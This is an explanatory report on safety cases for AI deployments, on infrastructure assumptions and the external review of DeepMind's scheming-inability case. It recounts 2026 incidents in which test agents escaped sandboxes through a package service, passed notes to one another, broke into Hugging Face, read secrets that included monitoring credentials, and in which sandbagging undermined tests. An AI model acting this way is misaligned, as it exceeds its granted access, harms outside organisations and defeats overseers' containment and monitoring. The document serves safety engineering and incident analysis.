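# Safety Cases for AI Deployment Infrastructure: Logging, Access Control, Networking and Configuration

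## What is a safety case, and which parts of an AI deployment lie outside the model?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have written safety cases for decades, and the companies that build the most capable AI models have been adopting them since 2024. For an AI system, part of the argument concerns what the model can do and how it tends to behave. The rest concerns the infrastructure, which here means the permissions, network paths, logs and configuration around the model, and the services that enforce them. People write, buy and set up these components rather than producing them through training, and any of them can be faulty even when the model behaves normally.

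### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives that define "safe enough", arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope in which they hold. The paper assumes a system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise. A checklist does not require such an argument, so a company can meet every item in a good security standard without explaining why doing so keeps people from harm. In the paper's example for a general-purpose model, the objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event killing 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. Nobody could measure a probability that small by watching the system run, so the safety case has to rely mostly on argument.

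The form of a safety case is easier to see in a simpler system. One example is a company's coding agent, a language model connected to software that lets it act. An engineer assigns the agent a ticket (a written task). The agent edits one repository, which stores the source code for the company's billing software. It runs the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted code, and fetches software packages from an internal mirror, a company server that holds copies of public packages. It writes its progress into the ticket system and sends a record of every action to a log store.

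One thing the company will want to show is that the agent cannot change the code of its other products. Claim, argument, evidence (CAE) is a notation that breaks such a claim into smaller claims and ties each to evidence by a stated reason:

- Claim 1: While it works on a ticket, the agent can change code in the billing repository and in no other.
  - Argument: The repository service accepts a change only from an account with write permission. If the agent can use no account with write permission elsewhere, it cannot change code elsewhere.
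  - Claim 1.1: The agent's own account can write to the billing repository only.
    - Argument: The service consults a single permission list whenever it accepts or refuses a change, so the list settles what the account can do.
    - Evidence: That list, exported on the day of the review, including rights that come from group membership.
  - Claim 1.2: The agent cannot obtain the credentials of any other account.
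    - Argument: Credentials could reach the agent only through places it can read, namely the sandbox, the repository, the mirror, the tickets and the log store.
    - Evidence: The results of a search of all five for stored passwords and keys.

The arguments can seem unnecessary in so small a tree, and people do leave them out. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise one published AI safety case for resting the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The argument matters because an exported permission list shows what the agent's account can do only if the service enforces that list. If administrators can override it somewhere else, the claim can be false even though the list is accurate.

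*Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook last revised in 2024, suggests that reviewers of the tree ask whether the evidence is strong enough for each lowest-level claim, whether the subclaims together suffice for their parent, and whether any subclaim is missing. Reviewers can make these questions concrete with defeaters, which are specific doubts that, if true, would undermine a claim or a step in the argument. Suppose that every change merged into the billing repository starts an automatic build job, and that the job runs under its own account, which can also write to a library shared by all the company's products. Claims 1.1 and 1.2 remain true, but claim 1 is false because the agent can alter the library through the build job without ever holding the job's credentials. The company can reduce the build account's rights, require human approval before the merge and add a subclaim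 about it, or weaken claim 1 so that it mentions the library. It can't keep the claim and leave the doubt unanswered. Writing defeaters down also guards against a problem the chapter warns of, in which reviewers accept the evidence in front of them and never ask which hazards the author overlooked.

Every such tree stops somewhere. The company will probably assume that the repository service and the processors in its cloud provider's data centre work, without examining the service's source code or the processors themselves. The system boundary is the line between what the safety case assures and what it assumes. Assuming more makes a case easier to build but weaker. Buhl and colleagues include assumptions in the scope, along with the conditions under which they stop being valid. In their sketch, the developer must prepare a new safety case once the model has improved by more than a stated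 margin.

Assumptions deserve the most suspicion when outsiders cannot check them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists the controls that a study of AI agents used inside their developers' own companies must assume, including segmented networks, substantial logging, human review before the agent's code is merged, and sandboxes for at least some agents. The paper cautions that some developers may not have all of these controls, and it says developers should disclose when they rely on a control that no outsider can verify.

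### From Windscale to frontier AI

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins et al., 2025) describes the change as one from compliance to goals. Regulators had previously prescribed design rules, and a plant that followed them passed. Under the new approach, the regulator set the goal and the operator had to show how its plant met it, on the theory that the operator knew the plant better and that written rules would lag behind the technology. Offshore oil and gas adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways adopted them after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988. Defence and aviation adopted them too.

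Safety cases are widely used, but their record is weaker than that suggests. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, and the review that followed showed how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. Habli and colleagues, who favour the method, concede that industries adopted it because it seemed sensible, not because there was conclusive evidence that it works.

Safety cases reached frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, in 2024. Clymer and colleagues published an early framework, Buhl and colleagues made the case for adoption in October, and the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety policies. The early cases mostly used an inability argument, which is that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for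 frontier AI training* went further in September 2026, calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. The company described full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

### The learned part and the rest

Habli and colleagues point out that an AI system typically combines models with traditional software, hardware and human operators, and they give the model and the surrounding system separate arguments within one safety case. In the coding-agent example the division runs like this:

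| Component | Its job in the example | Learned? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Reads the ticket and the code, proposes the next action | Yes |
| Agent program | Passes text to the model and carries out the actions it proposes | No |
| Accounts and credentials | Determine what the agent may read, change or run | No |
| Repository service | Stores code, accepts or refuses changes | No |
| Sandbox | Runs the code apart from other machines | No |
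| Package mirror | Supplies copies of public software | No |
| Ticket system | Holds tasks and comments | No |
| Network rules | Allow or block connections among all of these | No |
| Log store | Keeps the record of actions | No |

Only one row is a learned component, though a real company might well have more. For instance, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring includes classifiers and automated investigators that inspect what a model does. Such a monitor is also learned, so a developer has to support claims about it with the sort of evidence that claims about models need.

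Separating the model from the rest of the deployment matters because the two need different evidence. A permission list has a finite number of entries, each with a definite meaning, and an auditor can read them all. A model has no comparable specification to check it against, so developers estimate its behavior by testing it on samples. The textbook chapter *Safety* recommends treating every model as an unreliable component and building a safe system around it. It borrows an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas in time makes even a thin-walled tank safe.

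The valve works only if it doesn't depend on the wall, and infrastructure controls must likewise not depend on the model. A refusal by the repository service is part of the infrastructure, but a sentence in the agent's instructions telling it to leave other repositories alone is not, because it works only if the model follows it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents and defences against them, describes environment-level controls as limiting what an agent can reach or change "regardless of its internal logic". It recommends that separate services enforce the rules, so that a block holds even when something has subverted the agent's planning. Non-learned components are not inherently trustworthy, though. According to the textbook chapter, accidents often come from unexpected interactions among parts that each work as specified, and the build job above is an example.

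### Four kinds of component

Permissions determine what each account may read, change or run. If an engineer adds the agent's account to a group to solve a one-off problem, and that group can also write to the payroll code, the agent will edit that code the next time a ticket mentions payroll, though it behaves just as it did in testing. The usual remedy is *least privilege*, the rule that each identity gets only the permissions its task needs, and it takes upkeep. *AI Sandbox* (2026), a plan for a computing platform that research institutions and companies will share, specifies credentials that expire quickly, quarterly reviews of everyone's access, and a ban on the same person requesting and approving a change.

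Network paths are the connections that network rules allow between machines and services. If someone opens a path for a weekend migration and forgets to close it, the agent may run the project's test suite as usual, and one of the tests may send customer data over that path to an outside server.

Logs record what happened, when, and under which account. If the log store drops entries when it is overloaded, the company cannot show that the agent behaved well, even if it did.

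Configuration is the settings that all the other components run on, such as which software image the sandbox starts from or how long the log store keeps a record. A routine upgrade that resets one setting to its default can lift a restriction without anyone touching the model. Configuration faults tend to show up in other components. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a case from September 2026 in which a misconfigured network service gave a model in training an unintended path to the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes.

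Some agent frameworks, the software that turns a model into an agent, lack these components. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) classified a corpus of frameworks and found that 17% ran the agent's actions directly on the host machine with no isolation, and 40% kept no log of security events. These percentages are shares of software projects, not companies, and a careful company can run an unisolated framework inside a locked-down machine. But a company that installs such a framework and adds nothing has no evidence to support a claim about containment, the combined limits on what a running model can access or affect.

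OpenAI made changes in the same areas after its agents got out of a test environment in July 2026 and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI tightened network restrictions, reduced accounts' permanent privileges, removed potentially vulnerable shared services and began improving its collection of security logs.

### Why each setting needs its own claims

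The coding agent in the example is used internally. Its model has already been trained and evaluated, and the developer may later release it to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar sequence of research (including training and testing), internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It says that the company relies on different safeguards at each stage.

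OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that a model may not yet have completed its safety and alignment training while it is being trained, so a developer must rely less on its behaviour and more on containment. OpenAI has concluded that frontier training should take place with no live internet access. The developer can then make the simple claim that no path leads from the training machines to the internet. For evaluation, the developer must also show that harmful attempts stay inside the test, because testers often ask the model to attempt the harm that the safeguards exist to prevent.

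Neither claim suits the coding agent at work, because it needs tickets and packages to be useful and reads text that colleagues have just written. The company needs narrower claims there, such as claim 1. After a public release, the same agent may run on a customer's own computer, under the customer's accounts and network rules. The developer cannot inspect any of these, so they fall outside its system boundary, and only the customer can show that claim 1 holds.

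Evidence about behaviour also transfers poorly between settings. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that limited internal use of one model revealed failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which reason a great deal about the test itself respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, the opposite of what one might expect. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the tests are useful for comparing models, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often a given model will misbehave once deployed.

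Company policies cover development, internal use and external deployment unevenly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for models that reach the "High" capability threshold. Only for models that reach "Critical" does it also require safeguards during development, regardless of plans for release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models in external deployment, but covers those in internal use only in some cases. The September guidelines on safety cases apply only to reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Monitoring is broader, and by the end of October it covered all internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but only selected external deployments, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

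Outside assessors have begun to divide their work in the same way. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the plan for an assessment at OpenAI by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The plan has one claim about what training rewarded, another about what tests and red-teaming (authorised attempts to defeat a safeguard to find its weaknesses) can elicit, and another about what models did in internal use. A fourth claim, about whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, is the only one not tied to a single setting.

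Feakins and colleagues object to splitting a safety case by stage. They argue that safety engineers expect one case that follows a system from design to decommissioning, and that separate cases hide how early decisions cause later harm. An aircraft is safe to fly because of choices made throughout its design, and test flights without a crash are only part of the argument for its safety. The objection is sound against a company that writes a training case, files it, and starts afresh at release. It is weaker against separate claims inside a single case, where the link between stages can itself be a claim. For instance, if the coding agent's model had internet access during training, someone must show that it left behind no account or running program that the agent could now use. The evidence for that is in the training cluster's logs, which the team running the billing repository has probably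 never seen.

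## What does a safety case about model behaviour alone leave out?

Developers who argue from the model alone usually make an inability argument, which claims that the system can't cause serious harm. In the version that Buhl and colleagues sketch, the developer supports this claim with evidence that the system has not crossed any of several capability red lines. The argument doesn't have to mention accounts, network rules or logs. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a much more developed case of this kind, which an outside team later examined in detail.

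### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Phuong and colleagues set out the case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). They wanted to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model, could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend) while the company used it internally. They did not need to show that the model has good goals, which is much harder.

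Their argument has two branches:

- Severe harm requires two capabilities together. The model would need stealth, the ability to act without its overseers noticing, at the level of the most skilled humans. It would also need basic situational awareness, which means knowing facts about itself and its deployment and being able to use them.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.

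H stands for severe harm, S for stealth and A for situational awareness. The branches are H → (S ∧ A) and ¬S ∨ ¬A, which together imply ¬H. The logic is valid, so a critic has to dispute one of the branches. Because of the "or", the developer only has to show that the model lacks one of the two capabilities. But if the model turns out to have one, the whole conclusion rests on the tests for the other.

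Phuong and colleagues support the claim that severe harm requires both capabilities by citing earlier literature and drawing an analogy with employees. They argue that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the companies they work for, so an AI system under comparable oversight would need comparable skill at hiding. To support the claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro, they ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, using proxy tasks that stand in for the behaviour that would matter in real use.

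### Six reviewers, four person-months

In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in all. They worked from public documents, except that Google DeepMind clarified the intent of the top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

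They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases that team member Robin Bloomfield developed with the computer scientist John Rushby. Its standard is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. To avoid groupthink, each reviewer first read the paper alone and wrote down doubts. The team then checked the scope and logic of the argument, traced ways the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

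The biggest gap the reviewers found was the lack of a system model, a description of the system that the case is supposed to show is safe. They could not tell whether "the AI model" meant only the language model or also its scaffold (the agent program around it), its memory and its tools. Nor could they tell what it would have access to or how many copies would run. Even "internal deployment" was ambiguous, since it could mean within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome.

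Going further required a new system model with eleven components, including access control, a gateway to tools, monitors, logging and the people who approve or stop the language model's work. Google DeepMind's tests covered only one of these components, the language model.

The case has a loose period of validity. Phuong and colleagues extended the case to the model's "immediate successors" within four months, but did not tie that limit to anything measurable, such as a new tool or a higher test score.

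The reviewers also assessed how strongly the test results supported each claim by asking whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on a single task, in which the model has to notice that it cannot finish its work unless it changes a configuration file. A model might fail that task because it lacks situational awareness, gives up too easily or uses tools badly. The reviewers judged the results moderate confirmation that the model doesn't reliably show the behaviours that the tests measure, and only weak confirmation that it lacks the situational awareness that would matter in deployment. They reached the same two conclusions about stealth.

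Some of this criticism depends on the purpose of the safety case. The reviewers applied the standard they thought right for a deployment decision, but they could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used the case for one or had published it as exploratory research, where a missing system model is a smaller fault. They also praised the paper for stating its structure and some of its own defeaters more openly than most public justifications do, and said its gaps reflect the state of the field.

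Phuong and colleagues do not describe the oversight that their safety case assumes, so a reader can't check whether its "top human-level" threshold for stealth is right. This would be a weakness even in a research paper, because the level of stealth a model needs depends on who is watching it. When Barrett and colleagues first read the case, they noted that a model needs no stealth at all if nobody monitors it effectively, and they later listed this among the points they would have developed further with more time. The threshold therefore assumes that logs record what the model does and that somebody competent reads them. If the log store drops half its entries, a much clumsier model could cause harm unnoticed, even though its test scores are the same.

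### A faulty update and a forgotten server

The analogy with employees also assumes that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues cited two accidents in response.

CrowdStrike is a security company whose software runs on customers' Windows computers, partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company sent out a configuration update on 19 July 2024 "as part of regular operations". The update made the software look for a 21st input when it supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the mismatch got through several layers of testing, partly because every earlier test and release had accepted any value for the 21st input. The program that checked new updates also wrongly assumed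 there would be 21 inputs. CrowdStrike did not release the update in stages, which would have limited the damage.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, going by the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then it had affected 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's count in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices* (Doan and Day, 2024). Barrett and colleagues cite an estimate that the United Kingdom alone lost $2 billion or more.

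The other accident happened at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. In late July 2012 Knight installed new software on the servers that sent its orders to the market. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician missed one of the eight servers, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a second check. On 1 August the old function started up and kept sending orders to the market regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it eventually lost over $460 million.

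Knight had some safeguards, but none of them could stop the orders. An internal system sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed those messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the unwanted positions growing on a monitoring screen that could not block orders. The account where those positions accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any automatic control. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old function on those servers too.

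In both cases, people with legitimate access openly made a routine change through the normal channel, and the checks that should have caught it were missing or didn't work. The damage depended on how much the change could affect before anyone stopped it. An AI agent with the same access would not need exceptional stealth to do as much harm, so these accidents seriously weaken the claim that severe harm requires it.

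CrowdStrike is a stronger counter-example than Knight, though. Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm in the paper, so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight's loss was less than half the financial threshold. Phuong and colleagues could also object that both incidents were accidents, while their subject is deliberate and covert harm. But their top claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", and the reviewers understood this broad wording to be intentional. If Google DeepMind narrows the claim to scheming, it needs another argument to cover harm that a model could do by mistake. Controls that failed to stop a mistake would probably also fail to stop a deliberate change that looked like one.

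Barrett and colleagues describe how a coding assistant could cause an outage across a cloud service. An engineer gives the assistant access to systems close to live operation, and it submits a plausible change to some settings. The automated checks pass and a reviewer approves the change, but the new settings cause the outage under normal variation in load. In this scenario, the assistant needs to be able to write and modify code, but it doesn't need stealth or situational awareness.

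### Why test results don't travel

The CrowdStrike failure also shows that a valid test result may not apply to a new configuration. Every new Windows release of the company's software goes through Microsoft's certification tests, which, according to CrowdStrike, use the configuration files current at the time. The certificate is therefore evidence about the program together with those files, and the July update was a later file that the tests had not included.

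Tests of a model's behaviour have the same limitation. Suppose the company with the coding agent from the previous section runs it on a thousand test tickets, and it never changes the payroll code. If the test account had no permission to write to that code, the company has learned something about the account but almost nothing about the model. If the account did have permission, the result is evidence about the model, at least for tickets like the ones in the test. The company can't use a result from the restricted account to justify giving the agent broader permissions, because it hasn't seen what the agent does with them.

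New tools cause a similar problem by giving the model actions it could not take during testing. Settings determine what the model sees. Barrett and colleagues point out that a deployed agent can pick up knowledge of its surroundings from its instructions, retrieved documents, tool outputs and stored memory. Google DeepMind mostly tested the model in single sessions, where little of this knowledge can build up. So a model that scored badly on situational awareness might, without any change to the model, have plenty of it after a month of work in a company whose internal documents it can search.

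Testing could establish only so much even if the model's surroundings never changed. If a harmful failure has probability p on each use, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, a developer needs about 3/p tests without a failure. Barrett and colleagues report that safety engineers typically require a failure probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ for systems capable of severe harm. Showing this would take about three billion tests, all representative of real use. The calculation also assumes that the model does not sandbag, or deliberately underperform. A model that sandbags can fail every test of dangerous skills, and Phuong and colleagues acknowledged that they had not ruled this out.

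Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) conclude in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that developers and regulators should assure the deployed system rather than the model. Like the Carnegie Mellon textbook, they would treat the model as an untrusted part and check it from outside. They also recommend that developers stop trying to align models and concentrate on using them safely. That goes too far, partly for reasons given in their own paper.

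### What each kind of case can cover

| | Case about the model's behaviour | Case about the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer claims | The model cannot do a particular harmful thing, or does not do it | Nothing that runs under these accounts, network rules and settings can reach or change a particular thing |
| What counts as evidence | Results on sample tasks, comparisons with humans, records of past use | Permission lists, network rules, settings, results of attempts to get past them |
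| What makes it expire | Further training or a new model; new tools, memory or instructions; better methods for drawing out the model's abilities | A change to permissions, paths, settings or software; the discovery of a flaw in a component |
| What it cannot cover | Harm that needs only access; situations unlike the tests | Harm through actions and outputs that the rules permit |

Infrastructure cases can't cover permitted outputs because a deployed model has to be allowed to do something. The coding agent is allowed to write to the billing repository because that is its job. If it writes code that overcharges customers or has a security hole, the permission list is still correct and the logs are still complete. Similarly, a chatbot has to be allowed to send answers to its users. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a system's capabilities may cause harm without any failure. Their examples include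 someone using an AI research tool to learn how to make a biological weapon, or to run a campaign that sows discord. The accounts and network rules may all be working as intended in such cases.

A subtler example comes from one of Google DeepMind's own stealth tests, in which the model tries to influence a person's decision. Barrett and colleagues report that current models swayed people without detection 35–56% of the time. To do this, the model needs only permission to talk to the person. A developer could add a check on what the model writes, but Bloomfield and Rushby concede that it is hard even to specify what a correct output is for general-purpose assistants. The check would often have to be another AI model, and the developer would then need behavioural evidence about that model too, which raises the same difficulties of testing.

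People can also build an infrastructure case badly. Knight's compliance department had assessed the firm's controls the year before the accident and concluded that they satisfied the SEC's rule on market access. The SEC found that the staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order router itself malfunctioned. A list of working controls is evidence for a safety case, but somebody still has to argue that they are the right controls for the harm in question.

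### When the capability really is absent

Developers have good reason to rely on a model's inability to cause harm where they can establish it. If a model cannot do something harmful under any conditions, nobody needs to check permission lists or network rules to prevent that harm. For example, a model that does not know how to make a pathogen cannot teach anyone to make one, however many people have access to it. The conclusion also holds if the network is misconfigured, and it is most useful where infrastructure controls help least, such as on a customer's own computer that the developer can't inspect.

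Showing that a model lacks a capability rules out only the harms that require that capability. Knight's order router had no abilities that anyone would think to test for, but it caused harm because it sent orders very quickly and had access to the market. An AI model that is bad at writing code could also do a lot of damage if someone gave it permission to change live systems. A finding of inability is therefore a reason to relax only the safeguards against the specific harm that the developer tested for.

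The argument has also become harder to make for the strongest models. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could hardly claim that the models behind it lack the skill to attack another company. It looks difficult to deny that some of OpenAI's models have situational awareness, given how much they reason about the tests they take. These are not Google's models, and recognising a test is a different skill from noticing that a configuration file needs changing. Still, it would be strange to say that a model that thinks about being tested lacks basic awareness of its situation.

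For such a model, Phuong and colleagues' argument would rest entirely on the model's lack of stealth, because ¬S ∨ ¬A reduces to ¬S once A is true. This is a weak basis, because the reviewers found only weak confirmation of ¬S in deployment even for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a model that is good at stealth is the most likely to fail a stealth test on purpose.

This trend is unlikely to reverse. Barrett and colleagues observe that situational awareness makes a model more useful as an agent, and that stealth draws on planning and creativity, which customers also want. Developers are therefore working to improve the same abilities that a model must lack for an inability argument to hold. Inability arguments should remain usable for small models, and for harms that need specialist knowledge the model doesn't have. For a frontier agent with real permissions, a developer will mostly need evidence about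 what those permissions allow.

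## Which infrastructure assumptions failed in the incidents of 2026?

When a capable agent's safety depends on its permissions and network paths, its developer has to be right about what they allow. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both learned that their models had reached the internet from environments the companies believed were closed to it. In two of the three main incidents, the models then broke into other organisations' systems. The developer described the mistaken belief as part of a safety case only for the third, on 20 September. For the other two, readers have to infer the claim from the controls' purpose.

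### A permitted service at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true abilities, and relied on the test environment to contain the models. They worked as agents in sandboxes with no direct internet connection. OpenAI gave them access to the software packages they needed through an internal package service, a self-hosted third-party product. The service did the same job as the package mirror in the coding-agent example and had its own internet connection for downloading packages.

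The tests relied on a claim that no agent could exchange data with the internet. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the network rules blocked an agent's attempt to connect directly on 9 July. But agents could reach the package service, which could reach the internet, and a previously unknown flaw in the service let agents use its connection for their own purposes. The claim was about reachability, which is whether any chain of allowed connections leads from one machine or service to another. The network rules were evidence only that agents could not connect directly.

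A developer could try to defend the claim by adding that the service only fetches packages, but that depends on the vendor's software being secure. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, and the flaw was still undiscovered, so it would not have appeared on any list of known vulnerabilities. A safety case doesn't have to depend on one product having no flaws, though. A separate barrier between the service and the rest of the internet might have held when the service failed.

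OpenAI also meant to isolate agents working on separate tasks from each other, but this failed earlier and more simply. The agents shared one login for the package service, which let them leave files there. The first known file dates from 20 April. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note asking other agents to upload it, and other agents soon found such notes and added their own. They did this with the access OpenAI had given them, without exploiting a software flaw. An agent that installs packages has no obvious need to store files where other agents can read them, so a least-privilege review could have caught the problem before any agent ran.

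Once agents could leave notes, a way out that one agent found was available to the others, including agents in later tests. Testing agents one at a time would miss this, because each test measures how far a single agent gets by itself.

Between 10 and 13 July, agents looking for the answers to their tests broke into Hugging Face's systems. They used working credentials of Hugging Face users that they had found exposed online, together with flaws in the company's systems, to gain further access. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve its datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to part of its infrastructure. They also used the account of another company's customer for storage. OpenAI says the events did not affect its own customers' data.

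### Eight weeks of warning signs

Agents first used the package service to reach the internet on 26 May. OpenAI began permanently shutting down the tests on 19 July, nearly eight weeks later. By then, people or monitoring tools had noticed problems several times.

| Date | What someone noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of how the agents were communicating |
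| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual traffic inside the research network | Responders traced it to a test run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed an outage of the package service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
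| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the package service | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face on 20 July |

When OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, it removed the shared login from new work and blocked the route that agents had used to gain administrator rights. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. A reviewer that day could have cited those failures as evidence that the service blocked outside access. But they didn't show that other routes were closed, and OpenAI resumed testing without establishing this. Just after midnight on 8 July, an agent got through by another route.

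OpenAI published two accounts of the incident in August, and they differ slightly on the early signs. The technical report says some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says "should have". The second wording seems fairer, because in late May the team had seen agents reach the internet when they were not allowed to, which the claim said could not happen. In a safety case, this would be a defeater that had turned out to be true, and the owner of the case would have had to withdraw the claim or stop the work. Without a safety case, the people on call had to decide whether to stop, and they did not have all the relevant information.

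OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of its largest training runs and most internal coding, but not these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after using the investigation's findings to improve its monitors, and the monitors might have done less well with unfamiliar behaviour.

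### 956 secrets

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC. The tests were still running at 14:43, when agents read 956 secrets (stored passwords, keys and similar items) from OpenAI's cloud with credentials they had taken from a machine they broke into. OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

The assumption here was that an agent that took over a supporting service would gain little access beyond that service. The agent's own account had no permission to read the secrets, which made this easy to believe. But an agent's *effective permissions* are everything it can do once all roles, inherited rights and reachable credentials are counted. By that measure, the agents had far more access than any list of their permissions would have shown. Claim 1.2 in the coding-agent example is open to the same doubt, and to resolve it a company would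 have to search the package service's host as well as its stored files.

Some of the 956 secrets were credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI reports that agents read these credentials, but not that agents used them. The exposure still created a risk of common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once. Network controls and security sensors, which a safety case might count as separate protections, are much less independent if an intruder who gets past the network controls can read the sensors' credentials.

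The same day, agents running a different internal model regained administrator rights over the package service, using key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the service that anyone could read. OpenAI had no reason to think the two models were connected, but anything one run leaves in a shared service can still be there when the next run starts.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI, although outsiders support parts of it. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files, and had come across the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, investigated separately, but OpenAI says they examined the models' alignment. The description of permissions and network paths therefore rests mainly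 on OpenAI and its advisers.

METR and Redwood also examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

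### An environment that Anthropic believed was offline

OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic started searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. Three organisations were affected, one of them in four of the runs.

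Each test was a fictional hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from another machine. Irregular, a partner company, supplied the test environment. Its machines were connected to the live internet because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic believed that the environment had no internet access and told the model so in its instructions.

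OpenAI's agents had to defeat a product that was supposed to contain them, but in these incidents the path to the internet was open all along. To support the claim "this environment is offline", someone only needed to try connecting from each machine before the tests began. Anthropic lists this sort of check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. A safety case would have exposed the gap, because its author would have had to give evidence for the claim, and "our partner understands that it should be offline" doesn't look like evidence. Irregular's network settings had ended up outside the system boundary, among the things that Anthropic assumed.

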